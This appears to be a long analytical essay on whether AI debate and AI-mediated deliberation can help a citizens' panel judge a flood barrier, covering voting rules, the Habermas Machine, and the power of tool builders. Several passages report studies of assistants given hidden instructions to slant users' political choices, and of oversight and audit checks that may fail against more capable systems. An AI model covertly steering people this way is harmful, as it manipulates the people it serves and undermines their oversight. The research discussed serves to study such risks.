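|---|---|---|
| Simple voting | 31 of 72 (43.1%) | 45 of 72 (62.5%) |
| Confidence-weighted voting | 33 of 72 (45.8%) | 47 of 72 (65.3%) |

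Both improvements are statistically significant after adjustment for the number of tests, and 65.3% is the highest score people reached in the experiment. But the gain of 19 points combines the effects of debate and voting. Of the individuals who answered the same question before and after a debate, 58.6% were right afterwards. Voting therefore seems to have added about four points to the score after debate, and weighting added about three more. The difference between the two voting rules is two groups out of 72, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer either.

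Condorcet's formula predicts 62.8% accuracy for a majority vote of three independent voters who are each right 58.6% of the time, almost exactly what simple voting achieved. But groups of three are too small to show whether the judges' errors were independent. In the example of the misleading debate, a majority of three voters would be right 61.3% of the time if their errors were independent and 61.2% if they shared a debate. Researchers would need much larger groups to find out where accuracy levels off.

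The results suggest that shared misconceptions matter. In half of the 72 groups, most members had started with the true general belief about the topic, and 83% of these groups were right after the debate under simple voting. In the other half, most members had started with the false belief. Debate helped these groups too, raising the share that were right from 19% to 42%, but most were still wrong, and by Condorcet's reasoning a larger group of similar people would probably have done worse.

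### Whether discussion adds anything

After reading a debate and answering alone, 127 of the participants discussed the question in an online chat. Each chat lasted three to ten minutes and had two to four participants, plus a coordinator who encouraged everyone to contribute. Eighty people were right before the discussion and 79 after it, as six switched to the right answer and seven switched away from it.

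Another 105 people each joined a chat with two AI models, one arguing for each answer. The researchers did not tell them who or what they were talking to. The number of right answers rose from 57 to 60, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

A few minutes of typing is a weak test of deliberation, and discussion has done better elsewhere. In 2018 Joaquín Navajas and colleagues reported an experiment in which a live crowd of over 5,000 people answered questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Some then discussed their answers in groups of five. The average of just four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of the whole crowd's individual guesses. People can estimate a height by combining things they know, such as how tall a storey is. They have less to combine when they must choose between two statements about a subject unfamiliar to all of them. A flood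 panel would face both kinds of question.

The evidence that discussion can make judges less accurate is clearer for AI judges. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, telling some copies to hold the true general belief and others the false one. When the copies discussed a debate they had read, those in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, these rates were 54% and 5%, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49% to 44%.

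In panels that didn't need to agree, a copy in a minority of one gave way more often when it was right than when it was wrong. A copy that alone held the true belief abandoned the right answer 26% of the time, while one that alone held the false belief adopted the right answer 18% of the time. Panels of different models, which also had different invented personal backgrounds, showed the opposite pattern. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels of this kind from 58% to 64%. The experiment changed the models and the backgrounds together, so it can't show which of them helped.

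Enlarging the AI panels from three members to seven made no reliable difference, which is roughly what one would expect from judges with the same weaknesses. People differ more than copies of a model do, and the human discussions showed no comparable shift towards wrong answers. Still, the flood panel could easily guard against conformity by having members write down their votes before they talk and by not requiring them to agree.

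### How the Habermas Machine finds a common position

In a debate, a group chooses between two opposing cases. The Habermas Machine is instead meant to find a position the group can share. It drafts statements from the members' opinions, predicts how each member would rank them, and revises the top-ranked statement after the members criticize it. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who reason together under ideal conditions would come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* reports Google DeepMind's experiments on the system with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

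Participants usually worked in groups of five, but they never spoke to one another. Each spent five minutes writing an opinion, which averaged about 65 words. The model that predicted their rankings was trained on earlier participants' rankings of such statements.

The system used these predictions as votes in a simulated election. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* gives the Schulze method as an example of the voting rule. Suppose five residents of the port city have written about the flood barrier, and the system predicts these rankings:

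| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Build it now | Build it and compensate the streets outside | Delay |
| Two | Delay | Build it and compensate the streets outside | Build it now |
| One | Build it and compensate the streets outside | Build it now | Delay |

Three of the five residents prefer the compromise to building now, and three prefer it to delay. The Schulze method picks a statement that wins every such head-to-head contest, if there is one, so the compromise wins. If only first choices counted, it would come last, with one vote. The Schulze method also prevents several nearly identical statements from splitting the vote, which matters when a model writes all the candidate statements.

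After one round of criticism and revision, everyone chose between the first winner and the revised one. A single question took about 15 minutes.

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six. They made one member of each group the mediator and promised that person a bonus for every statement the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, though the human mediators were not professionals. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

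Participants also preferred the revised statement to the original between 64% and 68% of the time across three sets of groups. In a separate test, statements that took account of the criticisms ranked higher than statements from a version of the machine that was not given them.

The groups also became less divided. The researchers scored agreement as the percentage of members on the larger side minus the percentage on the smaller side, so a four-to-one split scored 60. Scores rose by six to nine points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement did not rise similarly when participants only read and rated one another's opinions.

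The machine's statements reflected the minority's views as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and by the researchers' measure their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. But the participants' own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. If a panel votes after such a process, its votes will be less independent than they were at the start, which helps only when the majority was right.

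### Agreement without accuracy

None of these results shows that the groups' views became more accurate. Many of the questions were largely about values, so the answers couldn't be scored against a key. Where facts mattered, nobody checked them, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement.

Suppose five residents all misread the motor tests and think a gate closes in 40 seconds when it takes 90. The machine could write a clear, fair statement arguing for the barrier on the grounds that its gates close quickly, and all five could endorse it. That deliberation would count as a success on every measure used in the experiments.

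The researchers also tried the machine in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, which matched the British population on age, ethnicity, region and other characteristics. Only these 200 of the 5,734 participants were a representative sample, although *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, a 2026 paper on scaling up deliberation, describes all of them as representative. The assembly met online in 2023 for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine questions. Support for trying to reduce the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country from 39% to 51%, but views on Brexit did not change.

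The researchers found no evidence that a slant in the machine's statements had caused these shifts, but opinions can change without becoming better informed. The assembly left out the stage in which members normally hear from experts and establish the facts, so they had little chance to correct mistaken beliefs about prisons or asylum.

The virtual assembly reproduced the main findings with a more representative group, but no independent team seems to have replicated them. The underlying model, Chinchilla, dates from 2022, so a current system might produce much better statements, though that would not remove the other objections.

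Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, suspect that generated statements may win support by being too vague for anyone to disagree with. In the port city, everyone might approve of "we should protect homes at a reasonable cost", but that wouldn't help anyone decide on the barrier. In the experiments, independent raters did find the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators'. But the groups were small, and *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, which shares several authors with the original study, warns that statements for much larger groups might become bland. Lazar and Manuali also doubt that people would be as open to compromise in real politics, where they have something to lose, as in an experiment.

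Another objection is that agreement is the wrong aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be steered towards consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record a disagreement as well as settle one, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair. This is a good defence of the statement as a summary of the group's views. But on questions of fact, the dissenting resident may be the only one who read the table correctly, and her objection is then more useful to the panel than wording everyone can accept.

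Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, propose that groups use such summaries to explore what they think, not to make binding decisions. A flood panel could use the machine to find where members disagree about cost or compensation, then hold an ordinary vote. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, similarly argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. Members who never meet have no chance to build the trust they may need if the barrier later goes wrong.

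### Deliberation with a knowledge test

Deliberative polls come closer to measuring whether people learn anything. The political scientist James Fishkin developed them because ordinary polls record what people say about subjects they may never have considered. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, then invite its members to an event that usually lasts a weekend. Participants get briefing papers that set out the competing arguments, discuss the issue in small groups with trained moderators, and question experts with different views. They then answer the same survey again.

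The surveys often include factual questions, so researchers can check whether participants learned anything. In *Considered Opinions* (2002), Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell describe a 1994 weekend in Manchester at which about 300 people discussed crime. Participants answered more of the factual questions correctly afterwards, and some of their opinions on policy changed.

Such gains are evidence that ordinary people can learn about policy, but they do not show that people reach better verdicts. The organisers choose which facts to test, and the answers may be in the briefing papers. A resident could learn the height of the barrier and the number of gates and still misjudge whether the gates will hold. Revel and Pénigaud also point out that participants choose among options fixed in advance, so a poll would not reveal that a better design was missing from the list.

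In the late 1990s, electricity companies in Texas used deliberative polls to help plan their power supply, a task similar to the port city's. The share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from about half to more than four fifths. This is useful evidence of what customers wanted after deliberating, but it doesn't show whether they correctly judged the companies' forecasts of cost and demand.

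Other studies of AI in group discussion measured how people treated one another. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, describe an experiment in which a language model suggested more polite wording to Americans arguing about gun control. People accepted about two thirds of the suggestions, and the conversations went better when they did. This might help a panel keep talking, but that is different from helping it get the right answer.

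| | Tested against correct answers | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Groups voting after an AI debate | Yes, on the question they decided | Judgments became more accurate |
| Deliberative polls | Yes, on background facts | Knowledge rose and opinions changed |
| Habermas Machine | No | Agreement rose |
| Suggested rewording | No | Conversations improved |

Only the first row tests the competence that Brennan's principle requires for a question like whether the gates will hold. Its evidence comes from 72 groups that the researchers formed on paper. Studies of the methods used most for real public decisions have mostly measured something else.

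### The time a panel needs

Fishkin describes a trilemma among three things people want from democracy: equal influence, wide participation and careful thought. An election gives everyone an equal vote but does not require voters to think carefully. A deliberative poll gives its members equal influence and time to think but leaves out nearly everyone else.

Careful thought takes a lot of time. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, set up in 2016 with 99 members and a chair, spent five weekends on abortion. France's climate convention of 2019–20 brought 150 people together for seven long weekends and cost more than €5 million. In spring 2025, the European Commission gave a panel of about 150 people three weekends to advise on the European Union's next long-term budget. People with more free time can attend more easily, so *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* warns that better-resourced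 groups may be over-represented. Paying members and providing childcare would help, but would also add to the cost.

AI speeds up the mediator's work, but participants still have to read, think, write and respond. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* suggests that 1,000 residents could form 100 virtual tables of ten, with the AI seeking agreement first at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally across the whole assembly. Someone would also have to check that the final statement reflects what people wrote and that the AI did not make up opinions. The paper suggests using debate or splitting the task for that check, so a large assembly might need those methods to trust its own summary. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* reports that certain groups are much less willing to accept AI mediation, so some people may refuse to take part.

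*Habermolt* (2026) proposes to save people's time by letting AI representatives deliberate for them. Lazar and Manuali question whether such representatives would be as varied in their thinking as the people they stand for, and whether the benefits of Condorcet's theorem would survive. The panels of identical AI judges make that doubt more serious, since a thousand representatives built on one model might all have the same blind spots. Residents who didn't take part themselves would also learn nothing from the discussion.

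A panel could save time less drastically by dividing up the work. The protocol of Li and colleagues might require about 190 leaf questions. At 15 minutes each, answering them all would take every member 47.5 hours, or about four weekends at 12 hours per weekend. If a panel of 99 split into 33 groups of three, each group would have about six questions and could finish in an hour and a half.

Three votes per question might be too few. Suppose residents answer 95% of leaf questions correctly and err independently. A majority of three would then be wrong 0.7% of the time, so the panel would have about a 75% chance of getting at least one of the 190 questions wrong. In that protocol, one wrong answer can defeat an honest debater. With 11 groups of nine, the chance falls below 1%, and each group needs a little over four hours. Larger groups would not, however, remove mistakes that all their members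 share.

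## Whether the builders of the tools become the real authority

Researchers who study debate mathematically separate the judge's answers from the protocol that chooses the questions and turns the answers into a verdict. They treat the human judge as a function H, which takes a question and returns an answer, and write the outcome of a protocol M as M(H). On the flood panel, the residents supply H, and the tool builder usually supplies M.

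A question in this sense includes everything a resident sees, such as the evidence and the debaters' speeches. If a resident would vote yes after one debate and no after another, H is the same function in both cases, but M has given it different inputs. So whoever controls M has power over the outcome whenever changing M would change the verdict.

### The same answers, a different verdict

Suppose three residents each answer two leaf questions, and the barrier is acceptable only if both answers are yes.

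| | Will the gates close in time? | Will the foundations hold? | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident 1 | Yes | Yes | Approve |
| Resident 2 | Yes | No | Reject |
| Resident 3 | No | Yes | Reject |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Reject |

One protocol takes the majority answer to each of the two leaf questions and then combines them. The barrier passes, because two of the three residents said yes to each question. Another protocol works out each resident's overall verdict and counts those, and the barrier fails by two votes to one. Both protocols are reasonable, yet they produce opposite results from the same answers, which philosophers call the discursive dilemma. Amplification tends towards the first protocol because it settles the parts before the whole, while an ordinary vote on the finished design follows the second.

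Different rules for counting ranked votes can produce different winners too. Revel and Pénigaud give an example with seven voters, adapted here to the barrier. Four residents rank "build it" first, "build it and compensate the streets outside" second and "delay" last. Two prefer compensation, then delay, then building. One prefers delay, then compensation, then building. If only first choices count, building wins with four votes. Under the Borda count, which here gives two points for a first place and one for a second, compensation beats building by nine points to eight.

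These rules matter most when a panel is divided. If 90 of 99 residents put the same option first, it wins under either count.

### Where a builder can change the outcome

Combining the votes is the last of several points at which the builder's choices could affect the barrier.

| What the builder sets | How it could change the verdict |
|---|---|
| Wording of the question | "Is the barrier safe?" or "Is it safer than what the city has now?" |
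| Rival answers | Approve or reject, with no option to ask for a cheaper design |
| Training of the debaters | One answer gets the better advocate |
| Admissible evidence | The manufacturer's tests count, but local fishermen's flood records do not |
| Leaf questions | A limit on turns ends the debate before it reaches the foundations |
| Instructions to judges | Approve unless someone shows a fault, or reject unless someone shows it is safe |
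| Combining votes | A majority on each part, or on the whole design |

*Building Political Superintelligence* describes an experiment in which AI advice on shareholder votes matched that of professional advisers quite well, but flipped easily when the proposals were slightly reworded. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) offers a way to test for this sensitivity to wording in politics. Researchers ask a model the same question twice, changing only a politically contested term, and see whether its stance moves towards the side associated with that term. The city could try this on its debaters before the panel meets, calling the design a "sea defence" in one version and a "concrete dam" in the other.

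A model's advice also depends on the evidence it can reach. According to *Building Political Superintelligence*, AI models advised left-wing voters in Japan to support the Communist Party, apparently because the models could read plenty on the party's website but very little from established newspapers or other parties. A debater could slant a panel's view of the barrier in the same way if the manufacturer published its tests online and the harbour office kept its records on paper.

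Organisers, experts and a language model can all shape the options before the public votes. Lazar and Manuali describe a project in which members of the public proposed policies and rated one another's statements. A language model drafted further policies from the statements that caused the least disagreement. The organisers then chose which policies to keep and which experts would refine them. Afterwards, the public could comment and vote on the resulting list.

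Instructions to judges can decide a case without changing anyone's beliefs. Suppose 15 panel members think there is an 80% chance that the barrier is sound, and 10 think there is a 40% chance. If their instructions are to approve a design that is more likely sound than not, it passes 15 to 10. If they must be 90% sure, nobody votes for it. The stricter rule is not obviously safer, because rejecting the barrier leaves the city without one. The residents should decide how sure the panel must be, because that is a value judgment.

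### How slanted assistants affect people's choices

A builder can also change what residents conclude by slanting the AI systems that talk to them. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested this with 299 Americans, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans. In one task, each participant played a mayor dividing money among public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. They chose a split, discussed it with an AI assistant and chose again. Hidden instructions made some assistants liberal and others conservative.

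Democrats who talked to the conservative assistant cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal one raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. People who noticed the slant were influenced about as much as those who didn't, while those who said they knew more about AI were influenced slightly less. Neither comparison was randomised, so other differences between the groups may explain the results.

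In a second task, participants asked the assistants about obscure political topics. On topics that liberals usually support, even the supposedly neutral assistant moved members of both parties in a liberal direction. A builder may therefore influence opinion even if it avoids adding a slant.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, found that instructions mattered much more than a model's ordinary leanings. A model told to argue one side of an issue moved people's attitudes over 10 percentage points further than a model without such instructions. Models without instructions had no detectable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out even the smallest effect the researchers had defined in advance as meaningful.

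This is reassuring about an ordinary assistant whose builder isn't trying to persuade anyone, but less so about debate, where every debater has instructions to argue one side. If the two debaters are equally persuasive, their effects should largely cancel out, so the builder's influence depends on how much more persuasive one debater is than the other.

To find where the leanings came from, Aldahoul and colleagues also compared three models before and after instruction tuning, the stage at which a developer trains a model to be a helpful assistant. Before tuning, the models' answers to American survey questions were mostly near the political centre. Afterwards, all three models' answers were close to those of people who call themselves strong Democrats. The shift happened at a stage developers control, though they may not have intended it.

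### Debaters and the side they favour

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether a debater's own view affects its chance of winning. They used 145 questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time. They first asked four AI models for their views repeatedly, in different words, and dropped questions that any model answered inconsistently. The models then debated one another in front of a weaker AI judge.

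All four models were more persuasive when they defended the view they already held. But when another AI model compared individual arguments, it usually rated the ones the models had made against their own views as clearer and more relevant. A city that checked only the quality of the arguments might therefore miss the advantage.

The debaters also adapted to their audience. When the researchers described a judge likely to disagree with a model, the model often chose to defend the judge's presumed view instead of its own. If the flood panel's debaters could choose their answers and knew that most residents disliked the mayor, both might attack the mayor's design. The builder decides how much the debaters know about the panel.

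Carro and colleagues interpret their main result as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. On a factual question, an advantage for the side the model believes is welcome as long as the model believes the truth. But if the question is whose houses should stay outside the wall, there may be no correct answer, and the advantage would favour whatever view the model acquired in training. The judge in this experiment was an AI model, so residents might respond differently.

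### Whether this is a new form of epistocracy

Revel and Pénigaud argue that letting AI determine what a public wants would be a new form of epistocracy, because people would be deferring to a system that supposedly knows best. They say that nobody can see how a language model weighs what people tell it, whereas in an election everyone can see that each person has one vote. They add that a model can produce a plausible justification for almost any result, so asking it to explain itself doesn't hold it to account. They also ask "who is qualified to resist" the model's judgment if people regard it as superintelligent.

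They object to a government treating AI summaries of public opinion as binding. The flood panel still votes, so the objection only partly applies to it. The objection applies more strongly if the protocol settles most of the matter before the residents vote, or if the residents feel unqualified to reject the result.

The builder's power also differs from epistocracy as Brennan defends it. Brennan would give people power because of what they know about political questions. The builder has power because it made the tool, and it may know a great deal about training models but nothing about estuaries or what the city owes its poorer districts. Like whoever writes a voter competence test, the builder might never have to pass a test of its own competence. Brennan's competence principle would give residents a complaint against a builder that designed the protocol carelessly or in bad faith. An epistocrat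 should therefore be as worried as a democrat about a builder whose competence nobody has checked.

### The optimistic case

*Building Political Superintelligence* argues that AI could give people more political power. It cites US research which found that voters knew more about their candidates and legislators worked harder where newspapers covered politics more intensively. AI can go further by analysing and explaining information. In the commentary's scenario, every citizen has an AI delegate that follows council meetings, reports decisions that affect the citizen and files the citizen's objections.

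This optimism is reasonable if the alternative is a panel without AI, whose members would have to rely on the designer's presentation and on whichever engineers the council invited. A debate would give the tool's builder some influence, but it could still leave residents better able to challenge the designer and the council.

The commentary acknowledges that companies currently own and control the agents that would represent citizens. It raises the case of a user who tells their agent to lodge a complaint against the company that made it. It proposes that agents have a duty of loyalty to the user, with technical safeguards that would reveal any violation. It also calls for outside reviewers with the power to halt a company's actions. A company could agree to this on condition that its competitors did the same.

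Those safeguards mostly don't exist yet. The commentary describes companies' constitutions for their models as memos that a company writes, interprets and enforces itself, and can rewrite the next day. It concedes that none of competition, public demand or the threat of regulation is currently strong enough to make companies give up much power. The case for AI as an aid to citizens therefore depends on reforms that its supporters consider difficult. The commentary's author discloses paid advisory work for Meta and the investment firm a16z crypto, among others.

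### Would the opposing debater expose the bias?

Debate has a safeguard that a single assistant lacks, because the opposing debater gains by exposing a bias, whatever the builder would prefer. If one side leaves out a failed motor test, the other can quote it. This should work well when the bias is a false claim or an omission that the opponent knows about and the panel can check.

Debate works less well when both debaters are copies of one model, because they share its blind spots. Training may also have made both less likely to criticise a product sold by the builder's business partner. The reward for winning would work against this tendency, but the builder sets that reward.

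One answer may also get the better advocate every time. Suppose a question is evenly balanced, and a debater defending an answer it favours wins 60% of the time against an equally able opponent that is arguing against its own view. If both debaters are copies of one model, they favour the same answer, so that answer wins 60% of the time, whichever copy defends it. If the debaters are two models with opposite leanings, either both defend the answer they favour or both argue against it, so each answer has an even chance. If two different models favour the same answer, it again wins 60% of the time, even if different companies made them.

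These figures are invented, and Carro and colleagues never paired a model with itself, but their results give some reason to expect the problem. A builder could test for it by having each model debate a copy of itself on questions where the model's leaning is known.

A debater also cannot challenge the protocol unless the protocol allows it. If the rules exclude the fishermen's flood records, the opponent can't quote them and may not be able to tell the panel they exist. The city could let debaters object to the rules in front of the panel, as lawyers object to a judge's ruling. That would help only if the panel or the city could then change the rules.

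### Civil servants and courts set agendas too

Every public decision needs someone to set the agenda. Officials draft referendum questions. Judges decide what evidence a jury may hear and tell it how sure it must be before convicting. In citizens' assemblies, organisers choose the experts and set the priorities and the pace. Revel and Pénigaud call this dependence on organisers the assemblies' major weakness, and say that assemblies have struggled to redefine the questions they are given. But outside control over the agenda does not by itself make the people who vote powerless, since juries work under such control and still have power.

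That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the panel must control everything to decide anything. But officials are subject to checks that a builder may escape. Rost points out that societies can delegate power to central banks and courts because they can monitor these bodies, assess their performance and take the power back. A judge normally rules on evidence openly, and a higher court can overturn the ruling, whereas a builder could change its model the night before the vote without telling anyone.

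Rost is mainly concerned with a superintelligent governor that understands its overseers far better than they understand it. A builder's staff are not like that, and a city can read its contract with the builder and cancel it. The builder looks more like Rost's governor if its staff cannot explain why their debaters win. The city could still cancel the contract, but it would have little basis for judging whether it should.

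A builder may also have much wider influence than an official. A clerk who words questions unfairly affects one city, but a company that sells the same debaters to 500 cities could bias all their decisions in the same direction. Comparing one city with its neighbours would not reveal the bias.

The reply therefore supports putting builders under the same kind of control as officials. The city could own the protocol, keep the model unchanged from the first debate until the vote, and publish its reasons for excluding evidence. These are ordinary conditions for a public contract, and residents could demand them without understanding how the model works.

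### Rival suppliers and rival debaters

The city could hire its two debaters from different companies. That would help if their models had different gaps and leanings, but competition does not guarantee this. Aldahoul and colleagues took real users' political questions to ChatGPT and gave them to models from five other companies. Three other AI models classified 883 sets of answers as liberal, conservative or neutral. Every model that answered gave more liberal answers than conservative ones, by 6.3 percentage points for the original ChatGPT answers and by 7.1 to 23.5 points for the others. The classifiers often disagreed, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a city that switched supplier might change how strongly the answers lean without changing the direction.

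Debaters from different suppliers may also differ in ability, but the method needs them to be equally able. In one version of the debates run by Carro and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 76% of the time, after the researchers balanced which side each defended.

Letting people bring their own debater addresses shared gaps more directly. Residents whose streets would stay outside the wall have the strongest reason to find what both official debaters missed. They could choose a model and give it their own records of past floods. But the barrier's manufacturer could bring a debater too, and could probably afford a better model. The city might pay for the residents' debater, as legal aid pays for a defence lawyer, and give both sides the same computing budget and word limit.

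Telling residents about a model's slant is easier, but it can also make them less willing to accept accurate corrections. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, a 2026 paper, AI models tried to correct people's misconceptions. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with a misconception fell by 1.20 points among people who had no warning, but by only 0.86 among those given a strong warning that the model was politically biased. The warning therefore made people harder to persuade even when persuasion would have made their beliefs more accurate. Residents who hear that a debater is slanted may also discount its true statements about the gates.

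### Open protocols and public choice of the rules

Publishing M would let anyone check how the residents' answers led to the verdict. If the city also published the answers, with names removed, a critic could run them through another reasonable counting rule. In the example of the three residents, the critic would find that the verdict depended on whether the protocol counted leaf answers or overall verdicts. The city could then tell the panel this and let it vote again.

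Readers can't tell from published answers what residents would have said about different leaf questions or after a different debate. Finding out would require new sessions with other residents. Readers also can't tell from a published protocol what the debaters learned in training.

Residents could also choose the rules. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) describes six levels at which an organisation can share power with a democratic process, such as a citizens' assembly. Here is how the levels would apply to the rules for the barrier debate if the builder held the power at first.

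| Level | Who sets the rules of the debate |
|---|---|
| L0 | The builder alone |
| L1 | The builder, after asking the public about matters the builder selects |
| L2 | The public drafts them, and the builder can amend or veto them by a procedure fixed in advance |
| L3 | The public, with no veto by the builder |
| L4 | As L3, and certain events, such as a new version of the model, automatically start a new public process |
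| L5 | The public also decides when and how such processes take place |

An organisation can be at different levels for different decisions, which helps describe what worries critics of the flood panel. The residents' vote on the barrier may be binding (L3) while the rules of the debate that produced it remain at L0. A city that advertised only the binding vote would mislead people about who decided.

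Most real examples are modest. Ovadya and colleagues discuss a project in which Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and rate principles for an AI model. Anthropic trained a research model on the results and used one of the principles in a model it released. The public's input informed the company's decision, but Anthropic kept control of it.

Ovadya and colleagues also warn against moving to a higher level before the process is good enough, since that can bind people to a bad decision. Residents should be able to judge some rules without help, such as whether objectors may bring a debater or how sure the panel must be before approving. They would find it harder to foresee the effects of a counting rule. If they asked the builder's assistant to explain the options, the builder would regain some influence, though less than if it had chosen the rules itself.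 The city could limit that influence by settling the rules before anyone sees the design, when nobody knows which rule would favour which side.

### Who judges the auditors?

The city could hire auditors to run the builder's debates on questions with known answers, such as whether older barriers kept the water out. If they used 200 questions, and residents normally got 15% wrong after a debate, the auditors should expect about 30 errors, give or take five. If the builder slanted only the debates on the 1% of questions in which it had a financial interest, that would add at most about two errors, too few for the auditors to distinguish from chance.

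The auditors would do better to look at the direction of the errors. If the known answers are evenly split between approval and rejection, unbiased debates should err towards each about equally often. If 23 of the 30 errors favoured approval, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 0.5% of the time. The auditors could also test more questions on which the builder stands to gain, such as those about barriers that use its partners' software.

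But the auditors choose the questions and decide which answers count as known, so they have some of the same power as the builder. Experts could check the auditors, but then somebody would have to check the experts. Adding more auditors may not help if they share a weakness. Rost argues that when a system is far more capable than the people overseeing it, checks that normally work independently begin to fail together, because they all depend on the same ability to oversee it. Three auditors would have a similar problem if they all used one company's model to read the transcripts.

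The city can make some checks less dependent on trust, though it can't end this regress by finding a perfect auditor. Anyone can see whether an old barrier failed in a storm. The manufacturer and the residents outside the wall can inspect the same audit, and each has a reason to find mistakes that favor the other. Voters can remove a council that keeps hiring discredited auditors, even if they can't follow the audits. These checks are weakest for a completely new design.

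The regress is not a reason to give the decision to engineers. Somebody would have to judge which engineers were competent, and somebody else would have to check that judgment. If the engineers used AI debates, they would also depend on the builder.

### Comparing the builder's influence with the panel's

A city could estimate how much the builder matters by changing the builder and the panel separately. Suppose it collects 200 questions about barriers and records the panel's verdict on each. Replacing the builder flips 20% of the verdicts, while keeping the builder and drawing a new panel from the same population flips 5%. On these invented figures, the choice of builder affects the verdict more than the choice of residents. The 95% confidence intervals would run from about 15% to 26% for the builder and from 3% to 9% for the panel, so the difference would be clear.

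Residents can't judge the same question a second time as if it were new, so the city would need new people for the first test as well. Some of the 20% would then come from changing the panel. The city should also repeat some debates with the same builder, because AI systems can argue differently each time.

In debates run by Carro and colleagues where both sides wrote their arguments at the same time, the AI judge gave the same answer to a question 84.5% of the time on average as the researchers varied the debaters and the sides they defended. This is a rough first indication that the debaters made some difference, but that the judge's own view of the question probably made more. The study used only one judge, so it can't show how much replacing the judge would have mattered.

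If the new builder's debaters are more honest, some of the flipped verdicts may be corrections, which the city could check on questions with known answers. The figure for the panel can be low even when the residents' views decide the verdict. If 70% of the city's residents would approve a design, almost every random panel of 99 would approve it, so redrawing the panel would hardly ever change the verdict.

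The city should therefore also test whether the verdict depends on what residents say. It could replace their answers with random ones and see how often the verdict changes. If yes-or-no verdicts depended entirely on the residents' answers, about half should change. If hardly any did, the protocol would be determining almost every verdict regardless of what residents said.
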